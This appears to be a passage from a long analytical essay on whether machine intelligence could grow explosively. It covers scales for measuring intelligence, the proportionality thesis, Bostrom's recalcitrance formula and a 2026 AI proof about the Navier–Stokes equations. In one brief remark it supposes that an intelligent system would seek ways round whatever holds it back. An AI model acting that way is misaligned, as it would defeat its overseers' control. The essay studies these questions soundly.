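Yudkowsky doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed every important cognitive threshold. Many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra, and some probably never could. Such a person, if immortal and immune to boredom, could still simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape, and would not understand linear algebra at the end. This hardly matters for a growth model, since the simulation would still produce von Neumann's answers, but the time it takes matters much more. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a person who did one operation a second would need about 300 million years to simulate one second of thought. Seven billion people sharing the work perfectly would need about 160 years to simulate an hour, and somebody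 would first have to write the program. In principle, some number of ordinary workers is equivalent to a smarter mind, but that number is useless for predicting growth.

Yudkowsky makes a good case that it can take a huge number of ordinary minds to match one better mind. He doesn't establish that there is any level above the human one that no number of human minds could match. As he concedes, every future technology that people can now imagine seems to be one that human minds could grasp. He rightly calls this weak evidence, since people could hardly imagine the exceptions.

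### Hanson's defence of simple agents

Yudkowsky and Hanson had already argued about this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's analyses were full of "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", except that they were more numerous and cheaper to build and run. Hanson's *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* (2008) answers that any model simple enough to use has to neglect nearly everything. Unless they have a reason not to, physicists treat planets as points and surfaces as frictionless, and economists treat people as identical, selfish and immortal. They can leave something out without thinking it negligible, but they have to judge in each case "what neglected factors and false assumptions would most mislead us".

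This is a fair principle, and for some purposes it supports Hanson's model. Treating machines as extra people works reasonably well for predicting what happens to wages when machines can do most jobs. But a model of identical agents can't show whether machines could find a design that no human engineer has found. Hanson admitted that, to a first approximation, economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are AIs or humans. He suggested capturing AIs better by modeling how they might copy themselves, save backups, run at different speeds, trade parts of their minds, or reveal their inner workings to prove that they were honest, but he did not include greater intelligence.

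Hanson's other answer, in *Test Near, Apply Far* (2008), is that abstractions are easy to invent but hard to judge, so a new one should first prove useful on familiar cases, where evidence is plentiful. For example, a theory of how Newton and Einstein made their great leaps should also explain ordinary insights, because there are too few geniuses to test it on. Headcounts, wages and capital have long been tested this way, unlike "returns on cognitive reinvestment."

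Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only ideas that someone could have tested before humans existed. Hanson replied that it was hard to say what evidence such an observer would have had, and conceded that some possible observers might not have had enough "to do a decent job". This matters because the arrival of smarter-than-human machines may be an event of the same kind. But the rule of using only tested ideas guards against oversimplified models. Hanson complained that if you take two things that speed each other up and leave out everything else, including diminishing returns, the mathematics will suggest growth to infinity.

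Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about what makes an AI better. Hanson suspected that AI systems improve mainly by accumulating many small pieces of knowledge and skill, and only a little through new designs for the whole mind. If he is right, the number of developers is a decent guide to progress, because a large community of ordinary developers can supply those pieces. Yudkowsky expected deep insights into design to matter most, and these are harder to get by hiring more people.

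### Experts and geniuses in economic models

Hanson's rule allows economists to model ability, because differences in ability between people are familiar in economics. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) starts from an established theory of how firms use experts. Each person's knowledge and each problem's difficulty are numbers between 0 and 1. A worker whose knowledge exceeds the difficulty solves the problem and produces one unit of output. Otherwise the worker either produces nothing or asks a more knowledgeable "solver", whose time is limited.

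Suppose that workers have knowledge 0.5, the solver has 0.9, and each request for help takes a fifth of the solver's time. The workers can't solve half of their problems, so one solver can support ten workers, and together the eleven people solve nine problems out of ten on average. Eighteen workers with no solver also solve nine problems on average, so the solver adds as much output as eight more workers. But only the team with the solver can solve problems harder than 0.5, up to 0.9.

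In this model the difference has no effect on output, because problems are plentiful and every solution is worth the same. That may well be true for a firm that handles customer complaints. In research, the hard problem often has to be solved before any other work can proceed, and having eighteen people who can't solve it doesn't make up for lacking one who can.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, which all have the same level of knowledge. The modeller sets this level somewhere below 1, so no AI knows more than the most knowledgeable people. Firms never use one AI agent to help another, because both can solve exactly the same problems. More computing power therefore increases AI output but doesn't let AI solve harder problems. Ide and Talamàs take the technology as given because they study how AI affects human workers and wages. They also mention a textbook example by Pancs in which "superintelligent"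 machines only match the most capable humans.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, distinguish more sharply between ordinary and exceptional workers. They place questions along a line with one known answer in the middle. Routine workers guess other answers by extrapolating from the known one, and their guesses get less reliable with distance. A routine worker's answer at distance d is worth 1 − d/q, so beyond distance q it is better not to answer. Geniuses work out the exact answer, at a cost that rises with distance, so their answers are worth 1 − ηd². With q = 0.25 and η = 2, the values are as follows.

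| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Genius | Routine answers worth one genius answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 4.6 |
| 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 22 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.82 | no number |

So economists can model a worker whom no number of routine workers can replace. Near the known answer, a genius is only slightly better than a routine worker. Farther away, the number of routine workers needed to match one genius rises steeply, and past a distance of q no number is enough. Putting more routine workers on the same distant question would not help, because they all reason from the same known answer.

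Agrawal and colleagues assume an effectively unlimited supply of AI geniuses, but these are at best as good as human geniuses, because their value of η is at least as high (lower is better). Human geniuses work on the questions furthest from what is known, where their advantage over AI geniuses is greatest. Answers from either kind of genius don't add to the stock of knowledge, and only the way a manager assigns the work changes over time in the model.

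No agent in either model builds a better agent. To model the process Good described, someone could let the AI's η fall below the human value, which would make it smarter than human geniuses, and add an equation in which AI geniuses working on AI design lower η further. The hard part would be justifying the equation. Neither team attempted this, and they didn't need to for questions about who will do which job.

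### The Navier–Stokes proof in human hours

A recent result shows how hard the conversion into human labour can be. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about ninety years mathematicians could not settle whether a smooth flow can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that it can, by showing that a fluid starting at rest under a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first ones started. OpenAI moved agents over from other problems along the way, so the total is at most 880,000 agent-hours.

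Counting each agent-hour as an hour of a mathematician's time, at 2,000 hours a year, converts this to at most 440 years of one person's work. But the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, units of text that average perhaps three-quarters of an English word, and a person talking without a pause would need about 5,400 working years to say that much. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI representatives, a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, enough to pay a mathematician $150,000 a year for a century.

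The effective-labour argument depends on how long human mathematicians would have taken to find the proof, and none of these figures measures that. Five people working on the question full time since the 1930s would have put in about 450 person-years. If the true effort was greater than that, as seems likely, people had already spent more hours on the question than the agents did and had not found the proof.

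The related Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, are a stronger example. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that these equations can break down even with no outside force. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, or two and a half years of one person's work. It is hard to believe that the problem needed only that much ordinary work to solve.

This does not prove that each agent was a better mathematician than a person. The agents also shared what they found much faster than scattered human mathematicians do. They exchanged 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI passed the most useful ideas from each group to others. The figures also leave out failures. OpenAI set agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem, and the whole effort used about 300 billion tokens. Ability played some part in the decision to try, since OpenAI started the project after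 a "step change" in a new model's performance, and it switched the agents to a further-trained version partway through. Giving the same problem to many more, weaker agents would help separate the effect of numbers from the effect of ability, but OpenAI reported no such comparison.

A dispute over credit makes the human share even harder to count. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at the rival company Anthropic, had already obtained a breakdown of the Euler equations with a smooth outside force, using an approach developed by two mathematicians in Madrid. According to Live Science, Buckmaster wrote that he had heard OpenAI adopted the same method after learning of their progress, and that the pair had been putting their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the work before its release, but it can't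 rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If any of this work did reach the agents, some human hours should be counted on the agents' side of the comparison. The agents could in any case read a cached copy of the internet, including much of what mathematicians had written about these equations.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had got far on a neighbouring problem, which suggests that humans could also have solved Navier–Stokes, probably given enough hours. A growth model would need to know how many hours in advance, but even the rough conversions made afterwards range from 100 to 5,400 working years.

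## The lack of a scale for intelligence

If human working hours are an unreliable measure of ability, a growth model that includes smarter machines needs another way to measure it. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the computer scientist Toby Walsh doubts that an intelligence explosion is inevitable, in part because it is unclear how to measure the intelligence that would be accelerating.

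Ord points out two separate problems with putting intelligence on a scale. People who agree that intelligence is real and important still disagree about what it is. Even if they could agree on a ranking of every AI system from least to most intelligent, they would still have to decide how far apart to place the systems. Ord thinks far fewer people have noticed the second problem. It matters a great deal to modellers, because the term A^p in a growth equation makes sense only if one mind can have twice the A of another.

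IQ is a ranking with numbers attached. Test designers rank people by their answers, then assign scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and, usually, a standard deviation of 15. A score of 130 means someone did better than about 98 per cent of people. A score of 200 would be expected in one person in 76 billion, about nine times as many people as are alive, so the ranking runs out of people before it reaches the range that a model of smarter-than-human machines would need. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky compares using IQ for machines to designing the first aeroplane around a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon.

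### Three definitions

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning that an intelligent system steers the world towards outcomes it prefers, in many different fields, without using much computing power. His blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a way to measure this steering in bits. The number of bits is how many times 1 must be halved to reach the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, which is a quarter, so the agent has achieved 2 bits of optimization. The best outcome would be worth 3 bits.

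Bits measure how rare a good solution is, which can differ greatly from how hard it is to find. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a program that has to print ten million binary digits, each matching its neighbours. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so a few lines of code score 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings encode a pleasant song, so a composer scores fewer. Yudkowsky replied that the digit problem seems trivial only to someone who can already see the short program that solves it. That is a fair answer, but a modeller who used bits to measure research ability would still have to explain why the composer scores lower.

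Efficiency is even harder to quantify. If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, dividing bits by operations gives them the same score, but Yudkowsky conceded that they may not be equally well designed. He thought he might have to settle for "a partial ordering among intelligences", in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. If two minds are each better than the other at something, neither ranks higher, and no single variable can represent them both. In 2013 Yudkowsky added that he had invented the definition for other purposes and that it might not suit the intelligence explosion, since historical records rarely show how small a target somebody hit.

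Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, do provide a single number. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and make this exact:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ whose behaviour a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The measure is attractive for modelling better minds and not just faster ones, because speed has no effect on the score. The agent is defined only as a rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far.

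But nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no general method finds the shortest program. The score also depends on the reference machine, roughly the programming language used for the descriptions, and Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts that choice. The measure also gives less weight to tasks that take longer programs to describe. Legg and Hutter note that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess, would score lower than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe. Designing computers would take a far longer one. A machine could therefore become much better at designing computers, the skill on which Good's argument depends, and its score would barely change unless it also improved at simpler tasks.

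The score also can't exceed 1. Hutter (2012) acknowledges in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that this limit, taken at face value, would make an intelligence explosion impossible, but he doesn't think it settles the question. People may be so far below the maximum that the climb toward it would look like an explosion to them, or a tiny lead near the maximum may decide who controls everything. He doubts that people are already close to the maximum, but can't rule it out.

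Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that an absolute scale of this kind is a mistake. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills over some range of tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. Skill alone doesn't show intelligence, because developers can produce it with unlimited training data.

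Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so a general fitness score makes sense, but even the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human thought is similarly specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. Any intelligence score therefore depends on which tasks are chosen and on a subjective judgement of how much each is worth. Chollet chooses tasks that matter to humans, and sees no reason why a machine could not learn them more efficiently than people do.

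Learning efficiency has the form of a productivity measure, which should appeal to economists. But what a machine can build depends on all its skills, including those it has only because its developers gave it more training data. A slow learner trained on everything ever written might design better chips than a quick learner with little training. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), whose title is almost the same as that of Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence is just learning efficiency, though he accepts that learning efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

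None of these definitions could go into a growth model as it stands, but Yudkowsky argues that research needn't wait for one that could. Early scientists could ask why fire is hot by pointing at the bright orange stuff coming out of a heap of sticks. Had they insisted on a definition, they might have defined fire as the release of phlogiston and built a false theory into the question. Defining self-improvement has caused a similar problem. If a program counts as improving itself only when, in isolation, it increases the length of the shortest program that could produce it, then one can prove that self-improvement is extremely slow. But that proof has no bearing on a machine that designs better chips.

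### The same progress on different scales

Chess skill is easy to define, since the better player is the one who wins more. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 40 Elo points a year. Ignoring draws, its odds of winning grow by about 26% a year and reach 10 to 1 after ten years.

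| Year | Elo lead | Strength relative to opponent | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 20 | 800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The Elo rating rises in a straight line, strength grows exponentially by about 26 per cent a year, and the percentage of games won levels off. All three columns describe the same games and rank the program's versions identically.

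Yudkowsky observes that exponentially more computing power has produced only linear gains in Elo, and lists this among the evidence that might suggest an intelligence explosion would fizzle out. Returns diminish steeply when measured in Elo, but they may not on another scale, so any claim about diminishing returns has to specify the scale. If each doubling of computing power added 120 Elo points, it would also double playing strength, and returns on that scale would not diminish at all. If each doubling added 60 points, playing strength would rise as the square root of computing power.

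The same thing happens in the growth equation. Let A be a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, so that dA/dt = kA, and let B = log A. Then

dB/dt = (1/A) × dA/dt = k

so B rises by the same amount every year. The growth exponent is 1 on one scale and 0 on the other, though the machines are the same. The assumption that each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its predecessor, as in Chalmers's example, becomes the assumption that each is a fixed step above it. Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", that more intelligent designers produce correspondingly more intelligent designs, likewise has no exact meaning until somebody chooses the scale.

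Some changes of scale matter less because they change the exponent but keep it on the same side of 1. If C = A^m for some positive m, an exponent of p for A becomes 1 + (p − 1)/m for C. For example, squaring the scale turns an exponent of 1.25 into 1.125.

Taking logarithms can change the type of growth. In Ord's example dA/dt = A log A, A grows super-exponentially, meaning faster than any exponential. But if B = log A, then dB/dt = B, so B grows only exponentially. A report that AI is improving faster than exponentially may therefore reflect the scale used to measure it.

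Ord found that a finite-time singularity depends less on the choice of measure. In the earlier example with an exponent of 1.25, A reaches 16 at year 4, 256 at year 6 and 4,096 at year 7, and becomes infinite at year 8. The logarithm of A to base 2 is 4, 8 and 12 in those years. It rises far more slowly, but it also becomes infinite at year 8, because the logarithm of a quantity grows without limit whenever the quantity does. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does. Similar measures always have their singularities at the same date, so a test for a singularity gives the same result whether it uses a measure or its logarithm.

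This improves on saying that everything depends on the scale. It helps less with forecasting, because hardly anyone expects the real quantity to become infinite, and descriptions of its growth while it is finite still depend on the scale. The dates of particular achievements, such as the year in which a machine first designs a better successor than any human team could, are the same on every scale, and so is the time from that machine to the next.

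### Scales that become infinite on their own

Ord's result applies only if both measures can grow without limit, and many natural measures of ability cannot. One of his examples is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to rate reliability. Suppose a system does tasks that take an hour each. If it gets 90 per cent of them right, it fails once every 10 hours on average; at 99 per cent, once every 100 hours; and at 99.9 per cent, once every 1,000. If it reaches 100 per cent on a certain date, the time between failures becomes infinite on that date. This is possible, because it means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind.

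Hutter had made the same point with chess. In his example, perfect play scores 1, and programs' scores rise steadily to 1 by a certain date. Converting each score, I, to 1/(1 − I) turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000, and the new score becomes infinite when play becomes perfect. Hutter found the original scale more plausible, because a program that scores 0.999 is hardly any worse than a perfect one. Both scales rank the programs in the same order, so his choice rests on a judgement about how far apart the programs are.

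Ord suggests distinguishing infinities that come from a poor choice of measure for intelligence from those that do not, as physicists did with black holes. The first mathematical description of a black hole, which Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916, contained infinities at the hole's edge and at its centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the edge was a "coordinate singularity", produced by a poor choice of coordinates, and that the one at the centre was not.

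One of the most widely used measures of AI progress is the time horizon developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly software work, and estimates the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The unit is human working time, so the scale has no obvious top. Ord notes that the horizon has grown exponentially, or perhaps faster, in recent years.

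Ord compares the time horizon to a mean time between failures. If a system has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the job in each hour's worth of work, it will finish half of all tasks that take a person 69 hours. At 0.1 per cent, the horizon is about 690 hours, and at zero it is infinite. A system with an infinite horizon could work indefinitely on the kinds of computer tasks METR uses, but it might still be less creative than people or need far more examples to learn something new. Another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. A growth model with the time horizon as its A could therefore have a singularity without containing any machine that was generally more intelligent than a human.

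The efficiency measures in recent growth models have a related weakness. With unlimited computing power, or unlimited efficiency in using it, AI systems could solve many problems. But much recent progress has come from training systems on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord thinks performance may level off where no such check exists, however much computing power is available. If so, even infinite efficiency would not guarantee that AI had overtaken people in every area.

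### Measuring intelligence by what it produces

Economists can reply that technology has no natural unit either, and that they model it anyway. In an equation such as Hanson's, Y = A L^α K^β M^γ, technology (A) is whatever number makes the two sides equal. If output doubles while labour, computers and other capital stay the same, then A has doubled. Output therefore determines both how levels of technology rank and how far apart they are. Writing A² in place of A would change the growth exponent in the equation for technology, but not the forecast of output.

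In 2008 Hanson proposed measuring intelligence with a production function that relates a system's output on a particular task to its inputs and features. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* raised several objections. Adding up different kinds of output requires prices, and prices depend on the intelligence of the people who set them. He also argued that ideas don't add up the way quantities of steel do, because two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. And data on what employers pay for a higher IQ cover only the human range, so they can't be used to price a chimpanzee's intelligence.

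These are serious problems for anyone who wants to compare all possible minds, but a growth modeller has an easier task, because Good's argument is about one kind of output, better machines. Suppose each machine has a month to reduce the computing power needed to train an AI system of a given quality, using the same chips and data. If the original machine cuts the requirement to a half and its successor cuts it to a quarter, the modeller can rate them 2 and 4, or count halvings and rate them 1 and 2. Each scale needs its own equation for how one machine's rating determines the next, but if the modeller converts the equation correctly, both versions predict the same computing requirements on the same dates.

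The test would reward efficiency as well as ability, because a successor that is no more able but twice as efficient can do twice as much thinking on the same chips. To isolate ability, the modeller could use problems that weaker machines can't solve even with more work. The scale of knowledge in Ide and Talamàs's model uses such problems, but it stops at 1, when a machine can solve every problem in the set. The modeller then needs harder problems and a way to join the new scale to the old one. Machines that can't yet solve any of the harder problems all score zero, however close some may be to succeeding.

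A model that leaves out the designers' ability, as some would prefer, implicitly assumes that changing it would have no effect, and that assumption is harder to defend than a rough scale. Yudkowsky imagines a critic who trusts the historical record of transistor counts and dismisses "knowledge" and "difficulty" as "made-up quantities with no rigorous basis in reality". In reply, he supposes that the engineers' minds run a million times faster, so that the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing passes in about 21 hours. It would be odd to insist that the next generation of chips would still take them a year and a half. His example is about speed, which is easy to measure, but the reasoning also applies to ability.

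## Whether smarter designers keep producing smarter designs

Even with an agreed scale for intelligence, a modeller would need to know how a machine's rating determines the rating of the machine it designs. Good's argument depends on that relationship, and nobody has been able to specify it with much confidence. Chalmers shows its role most clearly, because he splits the argument into premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails.

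### Chalmers's premises

He first claims that within centuries people will build AI, by which he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. He argues that brains are machines that people should eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers ought to do so much faster.

He then claims that within decades of AI there will be "AI+", a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. This requires a method of building AI that people can extend. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Machine learning is more promising, since better algorithms and longer training usually improve the result.

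Finally, he claims that AI+ will lead, again within decades, to "AI++", a machine as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. All of this assumes that no war, ban or lack of interest stops people or machines from using their abilities.

The argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ comes from Good. Suppose the first AI+ is AI₁, its designer is AI₀, and the difference in intelligence between them is δ. AI₁ can design an AI₂ that exceeds it by δ, AI₂ can do the same again, and so on. Chalmers prefers to treat δ as a ratio, so that the steps can't add up to too little to reach AI++. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, and each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, reaching it takes 49 generations.

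The argument that smarter designers keep producing smarter designs depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in a designer's intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in its ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and the first gain is 10 per cent, intelligence goes from 1 to 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33, and rises without limit. If each percentage gain is half the one before, the sequence is 1.1, 1.155, 1.184, 1.199, and it never gets past about 1.21. In an intermediate case, with gains of 10 per cent, then a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on, intelligence rises without limit but takes about 620 generations to double. Under diminishing returns, intelligence can therefore either level off quickly or keep growing indefinitely.

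Chalmers concedes that all these patterns depend on the scale, so he asks for a measure on which "far greater than human" has roughly its ordinary meaning.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller increases reaches a limit. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers pointed out that his definitions exclude such a series, because each machine has to exceed the last by at least δ. This is correct, but a sceptic can still doubt that anyone, human or machine, will be able to build the next machine in the series. Chalmers agreed that the proportionality thesis was "the key issue", and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

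A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences proposed a parody that shows how much depends on the thesis. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce still better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". The reasoning has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would believe the conclusion. Chalmers answers that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the brain would limit the gains. A machine's designer can change the machine's "brain", which removes that limit, but there may be others.

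Chalmers also gives a version that avoids the word "intelligence". Let G be any ability that can be compared between systems, such as programming skill, and let G′ be the highest level of G that a given designer can build into a system. Suppose that people can build a system with δ times their own G, where δ is now a ratio greater than 1, and that from then on G′ rises at least in proportion to G. After n generations, G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. This version helps against critics who deny that general intelligence exists, though other abilities will rise only if they correlate with G. It still assumes proportionality, now between G′ and G.

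His evidence for the thesis is brief. He expects a 10 per cent gain in ability to bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10 per cent. He says Alan Turing differed relatively little from an average person in design ability, but Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this example comes from a single moment, early in the history of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, and it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything. These objections seem right, because one example from the 1930s and 1940s doesn't show what the fiftieth generation of machines could design.

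### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky treats the same unknown as a return on investment, and explains it with the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team built it from uranium and graphite bricks and started it up in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, so the number of neutrons doubled about every 1,155 rounds, which took two minutes.

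The pile took that long to double because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come late, from the further breakdown of the fragments. Without these late neutrons k would have been below 1, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had alone given a k of 1.0006, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second. A reaction grows when k is above 1, and whether anyone has time to respond depends on the generation time, which is how long each round takes.

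For machines that design machines, k is the ratio of each improvement to the one before it. If intelligence grows by 10 per cent each time, the successive gains are 0.1, 0.11 and 0.121, so k is 1.1. If the percentage halves each time, the gains are 0.1, 0.055 and 0.029, so k is a little over 0.5.

In an "intelligence fizzle", one of three outcomes Yudkowsky describes, k is below 1. The argument is that most problems need exponentially more computing for each further step in performance, so an amount of work w yields an improvement of only log(w). Reinvesting that yields log(w + log(w)), and so on. If w is 1,000, the natural logarithms are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so the process is over after one round of reinvestment. In such a world, engineers might build machines as able as John von Neumann, but millions of them would achieve little more than one would.

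The sequence settles quickly because it adds 6.9 points of performance to 1,000 units of work as if each point counted as one unit. If instead each point multiplies a designer's productivity by e (about 2.7), a designer with 6.9 points does another 1,000 units of work, bringing the total to 2,000. The next round brings it to 3,000, and it never settles. The familiar finding that exponentially more computing gives only linear gains therefore isn't enough to show that improvement will fizzle out, because that also depends on how much each gain raises the next designer's productivity.

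"Intelligence combustion" is the case where k is slightly above 1. The world economy already reinvests its discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI would gradually raise the growth rate, each system would contribute only a tiny part of all research, and people would have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributes this rough view to Hanson, though Hanson hadn't confirmed it.

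Yudkowsky expects an explosion, in which k is well above 1 and each round is short. The people who invented farming, science and computers could not use the gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could rewrite its own software or rent more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

He warns against reading too much into the comparison with a reactor. Unlike uranium bricks, which don't push the control rod back out, an intelligent system would look for ways round whatever was holding it back. More importantly for modelling, a machine's k may change in every generation, since it depends on how able the designer has become and how hard the remaining improvements are. A modeller would therefore need a whole function rather than a single measurement of k.

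### Effort divided by difficulty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this function a simple form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Thorstad sets it out,

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. On its own, the formula is true by definition, so it doesn't explain how intelligence grows. Similarly, if a wall takes 50 hours of work per metre and the builders put in 100 hours a week, it grows by two metres a week, however it is built.

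Bostrom's account of intelligence growth becomes a formal model once it specifies how effort and recalcitrance depend on intelligence, I. Bostrom assumes that effort rises in proportion to I. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is then exponential. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and intelligence rises in a straight line. Bostrom sets recalcitrance to 1/I, so that every gain makes the next one easier, and the growth exponent is 2. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. These figures fit the equation dI/dt = aI(1 + I), in which people contribute a constant effort equal to the machine's initial effort.

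So the conclusion depends on the 1/I, which Bostrom takes from Moore's law. He reasons that if computers double in capacity every 18 months under constant effort, each further unit of capacity must be getting easier to add. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, citing an estimate that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of about 3 million over that period, and so did the number that engineers added each year. Their effort grew by a factor of 18, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 160,000. If I is the number of transistors, recalcitrance fell roughly as I^(−0.8) instead of I^(−1). That lowers Bostrom's exponent only from 2 to 1.8, which still gives explosive growth.

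Thorstad's other, more serious objection is that chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. If a machine's research effort rises only as the logarithm of its transistor count, the same equation gives growth slower than exponential. The disagreement is therefore about how much more research a machine can do when its hardware doubles. We can't learn this from the history of chips, because people did the research that improved them.

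### Evidence from brains and chess programs

Evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence, and Yudkowsky sees no sign of steeply diminishing returns in it. By his dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early human relative with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the later interval should have been far longer.

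He also argues from brain size. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. A more efficient way of thinking would have let our ancestors do the same thinking with a smaller brain and put the saved energy into, say, the immune system. Instead, their brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better ways of thinking must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, which is hard to reconcile with sharply falling returns.

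This evidence has several problems, most of which Yudkowsky discusses himself. The three species are arbitrary markers, with no measure of how much intelligence improved between them. Natural selection probably favoured intelligence more strongly as hominids came to rely on it, so the later gains may have needed more selection than the dates suggest. Language and shared knowledge may account for much of our advantage over chimpanzees, and a species acquires them only once. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, since only creatures whose ancestors became intelligent can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

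Yudkowsky's reply about selection uses a result from genetics. A mutation that improves its bearer's reproductive success by a fraction s has a chance of only about 2s of spreading to the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so in a population of N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes 875 generations to do so, while one with a 0.3 per cent advantage has a 0.6 per cent chance and takes 8,750 generations. If improvements to the brain had brought smaller and smaller advantages, evolution would have slowed drastically. This limits only how far returns measured in offspring can have fallen. If everybody wanted the cleverest mate, a tiny gain in cleverness could have brought a large gain in offspring, and nothing similar need apply to machine design.

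The main gap in the evidence for Good's argument is that natural selection was the designer throughout, and it never got smarter. At best, the fossils are evidence about recalcitrance, not about how much more a smarter designer would achieve. Yudkowsky reasons instead that if steady pressure from a blind process brought steady gains, a process in which each gain strengthens the designer should speed up. This is plausible, but if the gains were linear and effort rises in proportion to intelligence, Bostrom's formula gives only exponential growth.

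The growth could still be fast, because engineers can reach designs that natural selection almost never does. Freely rotating wheels have evolved only a few times, because the intermediate forms are rare. Yudkowsky therefore expects each step to be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, though he admits that the two difficulty curves could have different shapes.

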